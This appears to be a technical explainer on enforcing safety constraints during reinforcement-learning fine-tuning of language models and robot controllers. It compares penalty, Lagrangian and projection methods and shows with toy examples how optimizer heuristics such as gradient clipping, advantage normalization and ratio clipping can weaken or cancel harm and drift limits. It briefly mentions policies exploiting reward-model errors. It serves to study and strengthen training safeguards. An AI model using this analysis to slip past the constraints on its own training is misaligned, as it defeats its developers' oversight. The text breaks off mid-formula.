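# Optimizer heuristics and safety constraints in policy fine-tuning

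## What is being constrained, and what happens between the constraint and the weights?

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning takes a model that already works, such as a language model or a controller for a robot arm, and improves it by trial and error. The training program lets the model act, scores the results, and changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model may find behaviour that scores higher than it should, or earn its score by doing harm. Practitioners therefore add constraints that limit how far the model may move from an earlier version of itself and how often it may cause harm.

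A constraint written into a training objective affects the weights only through several numerical steps, most of which engineers added to keep training stable. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2020) lists nine such additions in the standard code for Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the dominant algorithm in this field. These additions explained most of PPO's gain in reward over its predecessor, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO). They also changed how far each new policy moved from the last one, which PPO's written objective is supposed to control.

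### The quantities involved

A policy is a model seen as a probability distribution over actions. A language model's action is its next token, a word or piece of a word. The policy π gives each possible token y a probability π(y | s), where s is the prompt plus the response so far. If a user asks for help with something dubious, the model's policy for the first token of its answer might be 0.5 for "Sure", 0.4 for "Sorry" and 0.1 for "Well".

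Training involves up to three copies of the model. The current policy π is the one whose weights change. The sampling policy μ is the recent copy that generated the latest batch of responses. The reference policy π₀ is the frozen model from which fine-tuning started.

Reward is a number R(x, y) that scores response y to prompt x, for instance 1 for a correct answer to a maths problem and 0 for a wrong one. Cost is a separate number C(x, y) that measures harm, in the simplest case 1 if the response helps with a crime and 0 if it does not.

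The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average for its situation:

A = R(x, y) − average reward of the responses to x

If four attempts at a problem receive rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular variant of PPO, also divides these advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, giving 1.73 and −0.58.

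The probability ratio compares the current policy with the sampling policy on one token:

r = π(y | s) / μ(y | s)

Suppose an update changes the probabilities of opening with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The ratios of new to old probability are 1.2, 0.75 and 1, respectively.

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some tokens to others:

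TV(μ, π) = ½ Σ |μ(y | s) − π(y | s)|

In the example, the total variation distance is 0.1. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this distance also equals half the average of |r − 1| over tokens drawn from the sampling policy. A single token's ratio therefore gives a noisy, one-sample estimate of it.

KL divergence measures the same kind of change on a logarithmic scale:

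KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) )

Moving the opening token as above gives KL(μ ‖ π) ≈ 0.024 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and swapping the two policies gives 0.023. By Pinsker's inequality, TV² ≤ KL/2, a cap on KL also caps total variation (TV). Here the two sides are 0.010 and 0.012. For whole policies, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) averages the KL over the situations that the trained policy reaches, so situations that it never reaches do not count.

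### Limits on the step, on drift and on harm

People often run three different limits together under the word "constraint".

A limit on the step caps how far π, the policy being trained, can move from μ, the policy that generated the data, in one update. Its purpose is statistical, since data from μ reliably predict the effect of a change only while π stays close to μ. TRPO uses an explicit constraint, maximizing the estimated improvement subject to a divergence of at most δ. The policies that satisfy this constraint form the trust region. PPO approximates the constraint by ratio clipping, which drops a token from the gradient once the ratio of its probability under π to that under μ has moved past a set range in the favoured direction.

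A limit on drift concerns the distance from π₀ over the whole of training. Its usual form is a penalty, with a coefficient β:

maximize the average of R − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the constraint, which is that a policy that maximizes only a learned reward may exploit the reward model's errors.

A limit on harm requires the expected cost, the average of C, to stay at or below a threshold d. This constraint is the defining feature of a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP).

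Limiting how much a policy can change in each round of training does not limit its total change over many rounds. If each round can multiply a token's probability by at most 1.2, the upper limit of PPO's usual clipping range, a token that gains the full 20 per cent each time will have 1.2²⁰ ≈ 38 times its original probability after 20 rounds. An opening that led into harmful answers in one of every thousand responses could then appear in nearly four of every hundred. The real increase can be larger, because clipping does not strictly keep ratios within the range. The limit can also be much higher than 1.2. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of an open-source training library, gives the clip range for DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model as 10, which puts the upper limit at 11 and allows a factor of 121 after two rounds.

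KL from the starting policy can grow faster than the sum of the per-round KLs. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which fine-tunes robot controllers, gives the example of a Gaussian policy whose mean shifts by the same vector v every round. Each round adds a KL of ‖v‖²/2 relative to the round before, but after K rounds the KL from the start is K²‖v‖²/2. Twenty rounds of 0.02 nats each therefore give a KL of 8 nats from the start, 400 times the per-round figure. *MMLA* (2026) proves a general bound on total variation from the start, which is at most the sum of √(κ/2) over all updates, where κ is each update's KL cap. With κ = 0.02, each update adds 0.1 to the bound, so after ten updates it reaches 1, the largest value total variation can take, and no longer rules anything out.

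These are worst cases, in which every update pushes in the same direction. Real updates partly cancel out, but a reward that consistently favours a harmful habit does push in the same direction every time, and the limit matters most then.

A limit on drift can reset between rounds of fine-tuning. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a language model in three rounds, using the newest model as the reference at the start of each. By the third round, the penalty measured distance from the second round's model, and nothing limited the distance from the original.

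Drift and harm are only loosely connected. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) uses Pinsker's inequality to show that if the average KL from the reference is at most κ, the rate of unsafe responses changes by at most √(κ/2). At κ = 0.02 that is ten percentage points, so a model that starts at 1 per cent unsafe could end at 11 per cent. Because κ covers whole responses and KL adds up over tokens, a drift of only 0.001 nats per token comes to 0.5 nats over 500 tokens, for which the bound is 50 percentage points.

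The bound also applies only to the prompts and settings used to measure the KL. Latif and colleagues trained with a safety instruction in the prompt and tested without it, so the small KL values they logged in training do not bound the unsafe rate in the test. Staying close to the reference can also preserve harm. Their starting model gave unsafe output in 15.44 per cent of test responses, and GRPO with a KL penalty left that rate at 15.25 per cent. For robots, Lu and colleagues add that limiting this kind of divergence does not by itself guarantee anything about collisions, forces or joint limits. Conversely, a model that refuses every request does no harm but is far from a helpful reference.

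A limit on average harm can still permit harmful responses. Dai and colleagues started by requiring every response to be harmless, but reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average cost instead. Their cost model scores harmful text above zero and harmless text below zero, so harmless responses can offset a harmful one. Ninety-nine responses at −4 and one at +10 average −3.86, which satisfies the threshold of −3 that they used in later rounds. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, avoid this offsetting by scoring each violation as 1 and everything else as 0. The average cost is then the violation rate, and a threshold of 0.01 means one violation in a hundred attempts.

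### One update, in order

The GRPO set-up that Latif and colleagues describe and the defaults in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* follow mostly the same sequence. In an example with one prompt, four responses earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The first response is harmful, with a cost of 1, and the penalty weight on cost is 0.5.

1. **Sample.** The sampling policy generates several responses to each prompt (eight in both set-ups).
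2. **Score.** A rule, a judge or a learned model assigns each response its reward and cost. After the penalty, the four scores are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.
3. **Form advantages.** The trainer subtracts the group mean of 0.375, which leaves 0.125, 0.625, −0.375 and −0.375.
4. **Normalize.** It divides by the standard deviation, about 0.415. The advantages become 0.30, 1.51, −0.90 and −0.90. The harmful response still has a positive advantage, because a weight of 0.5 was too small to outweigh its reward.
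5. **Clip ratios.** Tokens with a positive advantage drop out if their ratio exceeds 1.2, and tokens with a negative advantage drop out if it is below 0.8.
6. **Compute the gradient.** The result is a vector with one entry per weight, which gives the direction of steepest improvement. A KL penalty can join the objective at this point as a term of its own; Latif and colleagues gave it a coefficient of 0.04.
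7. **Clip the gradient's norm.** If the vector is longer than 1.0, the trainer scales all of it down to that length. The PPO code that Engstrom and colleagues studied used 0.5.
8. **Apply Adam.** This optimizer keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. Weights with small gradients and weights with large ones end up taking steps of similar size.
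9. **Change the weights.** The optimizer multiplies the result by a learning rate, one millionth by default in the Hugging Face library, and moves the weights by that amount.

Some trainers then return to step 5 and use the same batch again. Others discard it and sample afresh.

Where a constraint enters this sequence determines which steps can alter it. Dai and colleagues include their KL penalty in the reward and cost, so every step from step 3 onward can alter it. A KL term added at step 6 is not normalized or subject to ratio clipping. A harm penalty can enter before or after step 4. By default, the Hugging Face library adds up its reward signals and then normalizes the sum, while Girgis and colleagues normalize reward and cost separately and then apply the weights.

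| Form of the constraint | Where its weight or threshold enters | What acts on it afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Harm cost or KL penalty inside the reward | Steps 2–3 | Normalization, ratio clipping, gradient clipping, Adam |
| Harm cost, normalized separately and then weighted | After step 4 | Ratio clipping, gradient clipping, Adam |
| Ratio clipping as a limit on the step | Step 5 | Gradient clipping, Adam |
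| KL penalty as a separate term | Step 6 | Gradient clipping, Adam |
| Projection, which corrects an update that would break the limit | After step 6 or after step 9 | Any step that runs later |

### Weakening, cancelling and over-enforcing

A heuristic's effect on a constraint can be judged by comparing two updates from the same model weights and batch: the one the written objective implies and the one the trainer applies. The heuristic *weakens* the constraint if the applied update enforces it less than the written objective would. It *cancels* the constraint if changing the constraint's multiplier no longer changes the update. A constraint's effective multiplier is its multiplier after normalization and clipping, which may differ from the number in the configuration file.

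Shortening the whole update leaves the balance between reward and safety roughly unchanged, because a step half as long gains about half the reward and removes about half the harm. It therefore does not weaken the penalty relative to the reward. But clipping can cancel an increase in the penalty weight. This is easiest to see when all responses in a batch earn the same reward, so that only the cost penalty has a gradient. Suppose this gradient has length 3 at a weight of 1, and gradient clipping cuts it to 1. At a weight of 10, the gradient has length 30 and the same direction, and clipping also cuts it to 1, so Adam receives the same gradient at both weights.

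A limit can also be missing from the start. Hugging Face's library sets the KL coefficient to 0 by default, which Hugging Face describes as common practice. It also takes one optimizer step per batch by default. At that step the current and sampling policies are still the same, so every ratio is 1 and ratio clipping has no effect. Latif and colleagues, who also took one step per batch, logged a clipping fraction of zero for this reason. With the library's defaults, the objective therefore doesn't limit the policy's drift, and changing the clip range from 0.1 to 10 would not change the result. How far the policy moves depends on the learning rate, gradient clipping and Adam.

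Heuristics can also be too strict. Qi and colleagues consider a rare token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. Its ratio is 100, far outside the clipping range, so clipping blocks any further increase, although less than 1 per cent of the probability has moved. A common token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 moves about 19 times as much, but its ratio of 0.808 is within the range. As a limit on total variation, the rule is too strict for the rare token and too lax for the common one. This strictness is not necessarily safe, because the rare token may be the first word of a refusal that the training is meant to teach.

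## How do penalty, Lagrangian and projection methods enforce a limit?

Penalty, Lagrangian and projection methods are three ways of solving the same problem, the constrained MDP. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, write it as

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected sum of rewards when policy π acts, J_C(π) is the expected sum of costs, and d is the limit on J_C. Both sums weight the reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1, so later steps count less. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy that meets them all is feasible. For a language model that receives one cost score per response, J_C is the average cost of a response. For a robot, J_C might add up a cost for every moment spent in an unsafe area.

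Nobody can measure J_C for a new policy without running it. All three families therefore estimate it from data that the sampling policy μ has already generated:

J_C(π) ≈ J_C(μ) + (average of r · A_C) / (1 − γ)

A_C is the cost advantage, computed like the ordinary advantage but from cost instead of reward. The probability ratio r corrects for the new policy's different choices but not for the different situations those choices lead to. Each family of methods therefore needs a limit on the size of each policy update as well as a limit on harm.

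### A small problem

Suppose a model receives requests in pairs, one ordinary and one dubious. It helps with the ordinary request with probability q and with the dubious one with probability p. A flawed reward model pays 1 for ordinary help and 2 for dubious help. The cost is 1 whenever the model helps with the dubious request, and the limit is 0.1. So

J_R = q + 2p and J_C = p ≤ 0.1

The best feasible policy has q = 1 and p = 0.1, for a reward of 1.2. Without the limit, p would go to 1 and the reward to 3. Training starts at q = 0.5 and p = 0.05. The model's answers don't affect which requests arrive next, so the estimate above is exact here, and any failure comes from the method itself.

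### Penalties

The plainest method subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight w and trains on the difference as if it were an ordinary reward:

maximize J_R(π) − w · J_C(π)

In the example, the objective is q + (2 − w)p, and no weight w makes the right policy, with p = 0.1, the single best one. At w = 1.9 the best policy helps with every dubious request, and at w = 2.1 it helps with none. At exactly w = 2, p drops out of the objective, so 0.1 scores no better than any other value.

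Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same failure in a patrol task. Their agent moves among three rooms and must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and otherwise as much time as possible in the remaining one. Depending on the weights, the best policy either skips a required room, stays in one forever, or ties with every other policy. This happens because an ordinary decision problem always has a best policy that never randomizes, while a constrained problem often needs one that does, such as helping with exactly one dubious request in ten.

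Even where a good weight exists, it can be hard to find. Achiam and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a narrow safe zone. With a penalty weight of 1, it violated this limit heavily, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn reward. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) reports a sweep of weights on a task where the controller must end close to a target. The best weight was 350, while 100 was too weak to teach the constraint and 1,000 made the gradients so variable that training became unstable.

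P3O, the method of Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, penalizes only the excess over the limit:

maximize J_R(π) − w · max(0, J_C(π) − d)

This penalty is a hinge, flat up to the limit and sloping after it. With w = 3 in the example, raising p increases the objective by 2 per unit below the limit and decreases it by 1 per unit above, so the objective peaks at exactly p = 0.1. Any weight above 2 puts the peak in the same place.

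Zhang, Shen and colleagues prove that a finite weight is enough in general, as long as it is at least λ*, the multiplier at the constrained optimum (the largest one, if there are several constraints). λ* is the rate at which reward would grow as the limit loosened. In the example, moving the limit from 0.10 to 0.11 would add 0.02 to the reward, so λ* = 2.

The proof takes four lines. Write E(π) for the excess J_C(π) − d and π* for the best feasible policy. For any policy π:

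- J_R(π) − w · max(0, E(π)) ≤ J_R(π) − λ* · max(0, E(π)), because w ≥ λ*
- ≤ J_R(π) − λ* · E(π), because max(0, E) is never below E
- ≤ J_R(π*) − λ* · E(π*), because π* maximizes this expression
- = J_R(π*), because either π* sits exactly on the limit and E(π*) = 0, or the limit doesn't matter and λ* = 0

No policy therefore has a higher penalized score than π*.

The theorem gives w ≥ λ* as the condition for the penalized and constrained problems to have the same solutions, but w has to be strictly larger than λ* to exclude policies that break the limit. At w = λ* = 2 in the example, every p from 0.1 to 1 scores 1.2, so those policies tie with the best one. The third line is also less secure for a neural network than for the set of all possible policies, because the standard optimality conditions used in the proof guarantee only that π* is a flat point of the expression with respect to the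 network's weights, not necessarily its maximum.

Smoother penalties are not exact in this way. If the penalty is w times the square of the excess, the best p in the example is 0.1 + 1/w. A weight of 20 allows the model to help with 15 per cent of dubious requests, and no finite weight would bring that down to 10 per cent.

It might seem safest to choose an enormous hinge weight, but the weight also multiplies the error in the cost estimate. Zhang, Shen and colleagues bound the total error of the estimated objective by

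(1 + w·m) · γ · ε · √(2δ) / (1 − γ)

where m is the number of constraints, δ is the KL divergence between the new policy and μ, and ε is the largest average advantage, for reward or cost, that the new policy has in any situation. With one constraint and their weight of 20, the bound is 21 times what it would be for reward alone. At a weight of 200 it is 201 times as large.

A large weight can also make p drop too far when it exceeds the limit. Suppose each update moves p by 0.05 times the slope of the objective. Just above the limit, a weight of 3 lowers p by 0.05, while a weight of 20 would lower it by 0.9, enough to take it to zero.

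P3O either multiplies the penalty weight by a constant factor at every step, up to a maximum, or fixes it at 20 and normalizes the reward and cost advantages so that the same value works across tasks. The fixed weight then applies to normalized quantities, whereas λ* in the original problem applies to unnormalized ones. P3O also replaces the explicit trust region with ratio clipping on both the reward and cost terms.

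### Lagrangian methods

A Lagrangian method adjusts the weight during training. It starts from a saddle-point problem:

maximize over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

If π breaks the limit, increasing λ lowers the value without bound. If π complies, the minimum over λ is J_R(π). The π that maximizes this minimum is therefore the feasible policy with the highest J_R.

Algorithms usually work with the order reversed, looking for the λ whose best policy has the lowest value. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, use the known result that both orders give the same value if at least one policy meets the limit with some slack ξ to spare. They also show that the slack bounds the multiplier:

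λ* ≤ (J_R(π*) − J_R(safe policy)) / ξ

In the example, a model that always helps with ordinary requests and never with dubious ones earns a reward of 1 and has a slack of 0.1. The bound is (1.2 − 1) / 0.1 = 2, which happens to be exact. If the best feasible reward were unknown, but no policy could earn more than 3, the bound would be (3 − 1) / 0.1 = 20. This is larger than necessary, but it is also a valid choice for P3O's weight.

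Each round of training then goes as follows:

1. Run the current policy and measure its average cost.
2. Update the multiplier: λ ← max(0, λ + η · (J_C − d)), where η is its learning rate.
3. Train the policy on the combined advantage A − λ · A_C.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes the Lagrange multiplier λ as a learned price for violating the constraint. λ rises while the policy's cost exceeds the limit and can fall once the cost is below it.

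OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a manual page from an open-source safe reinforcement learning library, gives the code for PPO-Lagrangian, the most common Lagrangian method. The code clips the probability ratio only in the reward term and divides the whole policy loss by 1 + λ. At λ = 4, the weights are 0.2 for reward and 0.8 for cost. The division keeps the loss from growing with λ without changing the terms' relative weights.

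The table shows the example with η = 1 and the same policy step as before. Each step now moves p by 0.05 · (2 − λ).

| Updates completed | p (limit 0.10) | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.54 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 0.34 | 3.56 |
| 15 | 0.05 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 0 | 3.95 |
| 36 | 0.002 | 1.95 |

The multiplier takes eight updates to reach 2, the value at which cost outweighs reward. By then the model helps with 54 per cent of dubious requests. The multiplier keeps growing while p is above the limit, so it overshoots to 4, and the model refuses every dubious request for 20 updates. After that, p swings between roughly 0 and 0.2 every 28 updates and never settles. Its average is 0.1, as the constraint requires, but anyone who stops training at an arbitrary moment has about an even chance of getting a model that breaks the limit.

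Achiam and colleagues point out that this kind of method guarantees compliance only for the policy at convergence, not for the policies before it. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that in some problems the policies never converge. In their patrol task, the agent kept switching between policies that each failed the requirement, although the time it spent in each room was correct on average. Ding and colleagues prove that the violation, averaged over T updates, shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, which still allows large violations in individual updates as long as others offset them.

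The swings occur because the policy and the multiplier respond to each other with a delay. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues ran a Lagrangian method on the patrol task for 400,000 rounds. In one late cycle, the multiplier crossed its critical value at about round 382,000, but the policy didn't respond until about round 390,000, and the multiplier kept climbing in the meantime. In Achiam and colleagues' experiment with the four-legged robot, the multiplier lagged instead. The policy roughly met the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run. Costs then jumped because the multiplier was far too low for the new behaviour.

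Starting with a high multiplier doesn't fully solve this. Achiam and colleagues tried an initial value of 1,000 on simpler tasks, where it enforced the limit but could cut the reward substantially. They also argue that it would not have helped the running robot, because the multiplier can fall again before the policy learns to gain reward by breaking the limit. The multiplier's learning rate involves a similar trade-off between reacting too late and overcorrecting.

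PID Lagrangian methods, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel proposed in 2020, are a more promising remedy, based on control engineering. The weight depends on the current excess and the cost's rate of change, as well as on the accumulated excess. In the example, adding nine times the current excess to λ halves the peak of p from 54 to 27 per cent, and p then falls back to the limit and stays there.

Oscillation is still an active research problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) introduces a controller that also estimates outside disturbances and includes the classic and PID updates as special cases. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses methods in which a network learns a separate multiplier for every situation. Learning separate multipliers makes the oscillation worse, partly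 because the network can penalize safe situations near a hazard too heavily.

### Projection and local constrained steps

Methods in the third family try to make every update respect the limit. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, replaces the full problem with a simpler one that is accurate near the current policy:

maximize g·x subject to e + b·x ≤ 0 and ½ xᵀHx ≤ δ

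Here x is the change in the model's weights, g is the gradient of reward, b is the gradient of cost, and e is the current excess J_C(μ) − d. The matrix H converts a change in weights into an approximate KL divergence, so the last condition is the trust region. The solution has the form

x = H⁻¹(g − νb) / τ

where τ sets the length of the step. ν plays the part of the multiplier, but CPO calculates it afresh for each update, so it has no old value to lag behind.

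In the example, we can treat q and p as the weights and limit each update to a straight-line distance of 0.1. CPO's first update raises p by 0.05, which takes it to its limit, and uses the rest of the step to raise q by √(0.1² − 0.05²) ≈ 0.087. The implied multiplier ν is 1.42 for this update. From the second update on, p stays at its limit, ν is exactly 2, and the entire step goes to q. After six updates q reaches 1, and p never exceeds 0.1.

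Real problems are not linear, so CPO needs two safeguards:

- **A line search.** CPO tests the proposed step on the sampled data. If the estimated cost or KL is too high, it shortens the step and tests again.
- **A recovery step.** Sometimes no step inside the trust region can bring the cost below the limit. If p were 0.25, for example, a step of 0.1 could only bring it down to 0.15. CPO then ignores reward and moves in the direction that lowers cost fastest.

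Its formal guarantee is weak. If μ satisfies the constraint, the cost after an exact CPO update is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε_C / (1 − γ)²

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any situation. At the settings Achiam and colleagues used in their experiments (γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01), the second term is about 5,600 times ε_C. An ε_C of just 0.01 would allow an excess of 56, when their limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. In practice CPO stayed far closer to its limits than this. Achiam and colleagues also gave it a safety margin by adding the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state to the cost.

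*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) splits each update into two steps. The first takes the best step for reward inside the trust region, ignoring cost. If the result breaks the limit, the second moves the policy to the nearest point that satisfies the linearized constraint, measured by either Euclidean distance between weights or KL divergence.

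In the example, the reward step raises q by 0.045 and p by 0.089, which takes p to 0.139. The projection then brings p back to 0.1 and leaves q unchanged. Because much of each reward step goes into a change that the projection undoes, PCPO needs twelve updates to bring q to 1, where CPO needed six. *CSPO* (2026) describes this trade-off as a simpler update in exchange for enforcing feasibility only after the reward step. The toy result does not show which method is better on real tasks, where Yang and colleagues reported higher reward and fewer violations for PCPO.

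PCPO does not need a line search or a separate recovery step. From p = 0.25, its projection moves p straight to 0.1. But the total step is 0.157, well outside the trust region of 0.1, and in a real problem the cost estimate would be less reliable at that distance. Accordingly, in Yang and colleagues' bounds, the worst-case violation grows with how far the policy exceeds the limit at the start of the update.

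Both methods have to solve equations involving H, which has one row and one column for every weight in the network. First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) avoids this. Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, start with the best update over all possible policies, whether or not the network can represent it:

π*(a | s) ∝ μ(a | s) · exp( (A − νA_C) / T )

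The policy π* makes actions with high reward advantages more likely and those with high cost advantages less likely, and the temperature T controls how far the probabilities move. FOCOPS then trains the network towards π* with ordinary gradient steps. It skips situations where the policy has already moved too far from μ, and it stops early if the average KL exceeds δ.

In theory, solving a further optimization problem gives T and ν for every update. This takes too much computation in practice, so FOCOPS fixes T, at 1.5 in the best runs, and adjusts ν with the same rule as a Lagrangian method. It therefore has some of the same delay as Lagrangian methods. In the example, ν would need to be 0.88 for the first update to meet the limit exactly. If ν starts at 0, π* helps with 17 per cent of dubious requests. Like CPO, FOCOPS has a worst-case bound on cost, but the bound applies to π*, which the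 trained network only approximates.

### What each method assumes of the optimizer

A fixed penalty works only if the optimizer preserves the relative size of the reward and cost gradients. Suppose some step between the objective and the policy's weights halves the cost gradient and leaves the reward gradient unchanged. A hinge weight of 3 then acts like 1.5, which is below the 2 that the example requires, and p goes to 1. The method doesn't correct this, because the hinge weight stays the same however high the cost climbs. A hinge weight of 20 would still be large enough if it were reduced to just over a tenth of its strength, but it causes the larger errors and rougher steps described above. The hinge's one advantage over a plain weighted sum is that making its cost term too strong doesn't change the best policy, whereas in a plain sum it drives p to zero.

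A Lagrangian method requires only that raising the multiplier eventually lowers the cost. If the optimizer halves the cost gradient, λ rises until it is centred on 4 instead of 2, which restores the balance between reward and cost. This works because the multiplier update uses the raw measured cost, before any normalization or clipping. The correction can take a while, however, and the policy breaks the limit in the meantime. The rescaling also has to be roughly constant. Girgis and colleagues found that if the trainer combines reward and costs before normalizing, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the other terms. If a heuristic removes the cost gradient altogether, λ climbs without affecting the policy, then weights the cost too heavily when the gradient returns.

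A cap on the multiplier can prevent this correction. With a cap of 3 in the example and a halved cost gradient, the effective multiplier can't exceed 1.5, and the method fails just as the fixed penalty did. Ding and colleagues derive their cap from the slack of a known safe policy and set it at twice the largest possible value of λ*. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses the largest tested weight at which average return stays above 75 per cent of its unpenalized level. That rule protects return but doesn't ensure that the cap is high enough to enforce the limit. In those experiments the average multiplier peaked at only 25 to 46 per cent of the cap, so the cap seems to have been high enough. Zhang, Vuong and Ross found that removing the cap from FOCOPS reduced performance by only 0.3 per cent on average, which suggests that a tight cap often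 isn't worth the risk.

CPO and PCPO assume that the step applied to the weights is the step they computed. In the example, CPO's first computed step would raise p by 0.05, exactly to the limit. If the optimizer doubles that part of the step, p ends at 0.15. The next update computes a reduction of 0.05, which the optimizer also doubles, taking p back to 0.05. The policy keeps alternating between these two values and breaks the limit after every other update. A Lagrangian method could gradually adapt to a persistent distortion like this, but CPO and PCPO carry nothing over from one update to the next that would let them correct for it.

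They also depend on the scale of the cost gradient, because they compare it directly with the measured excess. If the estimate of b is twice its true size, an update from p = 0.15 lowers p by only 0.025 and leaves the policy above the limit. Achiam and colleagues had this problem with their more complex robots, where one setting of the advantage estimator made the cost gradient look much larger than it was. CPO took unsafe steps until they changed that setting.

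## Does ratio clipping keep the policy inside its trust region?

Penalty, Lagrangian and projection methods need the new policy π to stay close to the sampling policy μ. PPO relies on ratio clipping for this. Clipping reduces how far the policy moves, but it does not enforce a trust region. It removes the gradient from a clipped token, but gradients from other tokens can still change that token's probability. In robot-control experiments, the average KL per update stayed small anyway, largely because the learning rates were small. In language models, the ratio is also a poor measure of how much probability has moved.

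### From TRPO's constraint to PPO's mask

TRPO solves a constrained problem at every update:

maximize the average of r · A subject to KL(μ ‖ π) ≤ δ

The justification is a lower bound on the new policy's expected return J(π). If L(π) is the estimate of that return from μ's data, then

J(π) ≥ L(π) − C · (largest KL in any situation), where C = 4γ · max|A| / (1 − γ)²

The two sides are equal at π = μ, so any policy that raises the right-hand side is at least as good as μ. But at γ = 0.99, C is 39,600 times the largest advantage, and a penalty that large would allow only tiny steps. TRPO therefore uses a fixed limit δ instead. In practice, it applies this limit to the average KL over the sampled situations, not the largest.

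The average KL between two policies can be small even when behaviour changes greatly in a few situations. Suppose that in one of every hundred situations a model refuses 99 per cent of the time, and an update cuts this to 1 per cent while leaving the other 99 situations unchanged. The KL in that one situation is 4.5 nats, but the average over all hundred is 0.045, which is within the limit of 0.07 that Engstrom and colleagues used for a simulated humanoid.

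TRPO's step also requires second-order information, which is expensive to compute for large networks. PPO drops the constraint and changes the objective:

maximize the average of min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function replaces r by the nearest value inside the range. If r = 1.3, A = 1 and ε = 0.2, the minimum is 1.2, and it stays at 1.2 however much further r rises. A constant has no gradient, so the objective works as a mask on individual tokens:

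| | Ratio below 0.8 | Ratio from 0.8 to 1.2 | Ratio above 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive advantage | Pushes up | Pushes up | No gradient |
| Negative advantage | No gradient | Pushes down | Pushes down |

The minimum keeps the mask one-sided. A token with a positive advantage that has become less likely still has a gradient, which can correct the mistake. In *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) tried PPO without the minimum, so that tokens lost their gradient on both sides of the range, and it failed on every task in their comparison. A drawback of the one-sided mask is that a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 also keeps its gradient, which the ratio multiplies by 5.

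### Why a masked token can keep moving

Suppose μ opened its answers with "Sure", "Sorry" and "Well" with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and several steps on the same batch have changed these to 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06. "Sure" has a positive advantage and a ratio of 1.22, so PPO has removed its gradient. "Sorry" has a negative advantage and a ratio of 0.825, so PPO still lowers its probability. If the next step lowers "Sorry" to 0.29 and the other two tokens gain the freed probability in proportion to their current probabilities, "Sure" rises to 0.646 and its ratio rises from 1.22 to 1.29, even though its own term in the objective contributes no gradient.

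Wang and colleagues prove the general version. A small step of size β along the gradient of the whole objective changes a token's ratio by approximately

β · ⟨∇(objective), ∇r⟩

where the brackets denote the inner product. A masked token contributes nothing to the first gradient, so the other tokens in the batch determine the sign. If their gradients point in a similar direction to the masked token's own, the ratio moves further out. Over a million samples from their benchmark tasks, this condition held for 25 to 45 per cent, depending on the task. Momentum in the optimizer can have the same effect, because it carries forward gradients from before the mask applied.

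A zero gradient also does nothing to move a token's probability ratio back into the clipping range. This matters most after the first step on a batch, which clipping does not affect. If that step is too large, many tokens' ratios leave the range at once, and masking their gradients does not bring them back.

### What bounded ratios would guarantee

Even if clipping kept every sampled token's ratio within its range, the policy could still leave the trust region. Wang and colleagues show that the KL divergence can be infinite while the sampled token's ratio stays between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Suppose the sampled token is "Well" and its probability stays at 0.1, while the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.4 to 0. The ratio for "Well" is exactly 1, but total variation is 0.4, KL(μ ‖ π) is infinite, and the model can no longer open with a refusal.

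Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reply in *Simple Policy Optimization* that this is an extreme case involving a single data point, whereas training uses batches. Limiting the ratios across a large enough batch should limit total variation on average.

Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022), in *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, give a condition under which the limit is strict. If the ratio lies between M₁ and M₂ for every action in every situation, then

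largest TV ≤ min( 1/M₁ − 1, M₂ − 1 )

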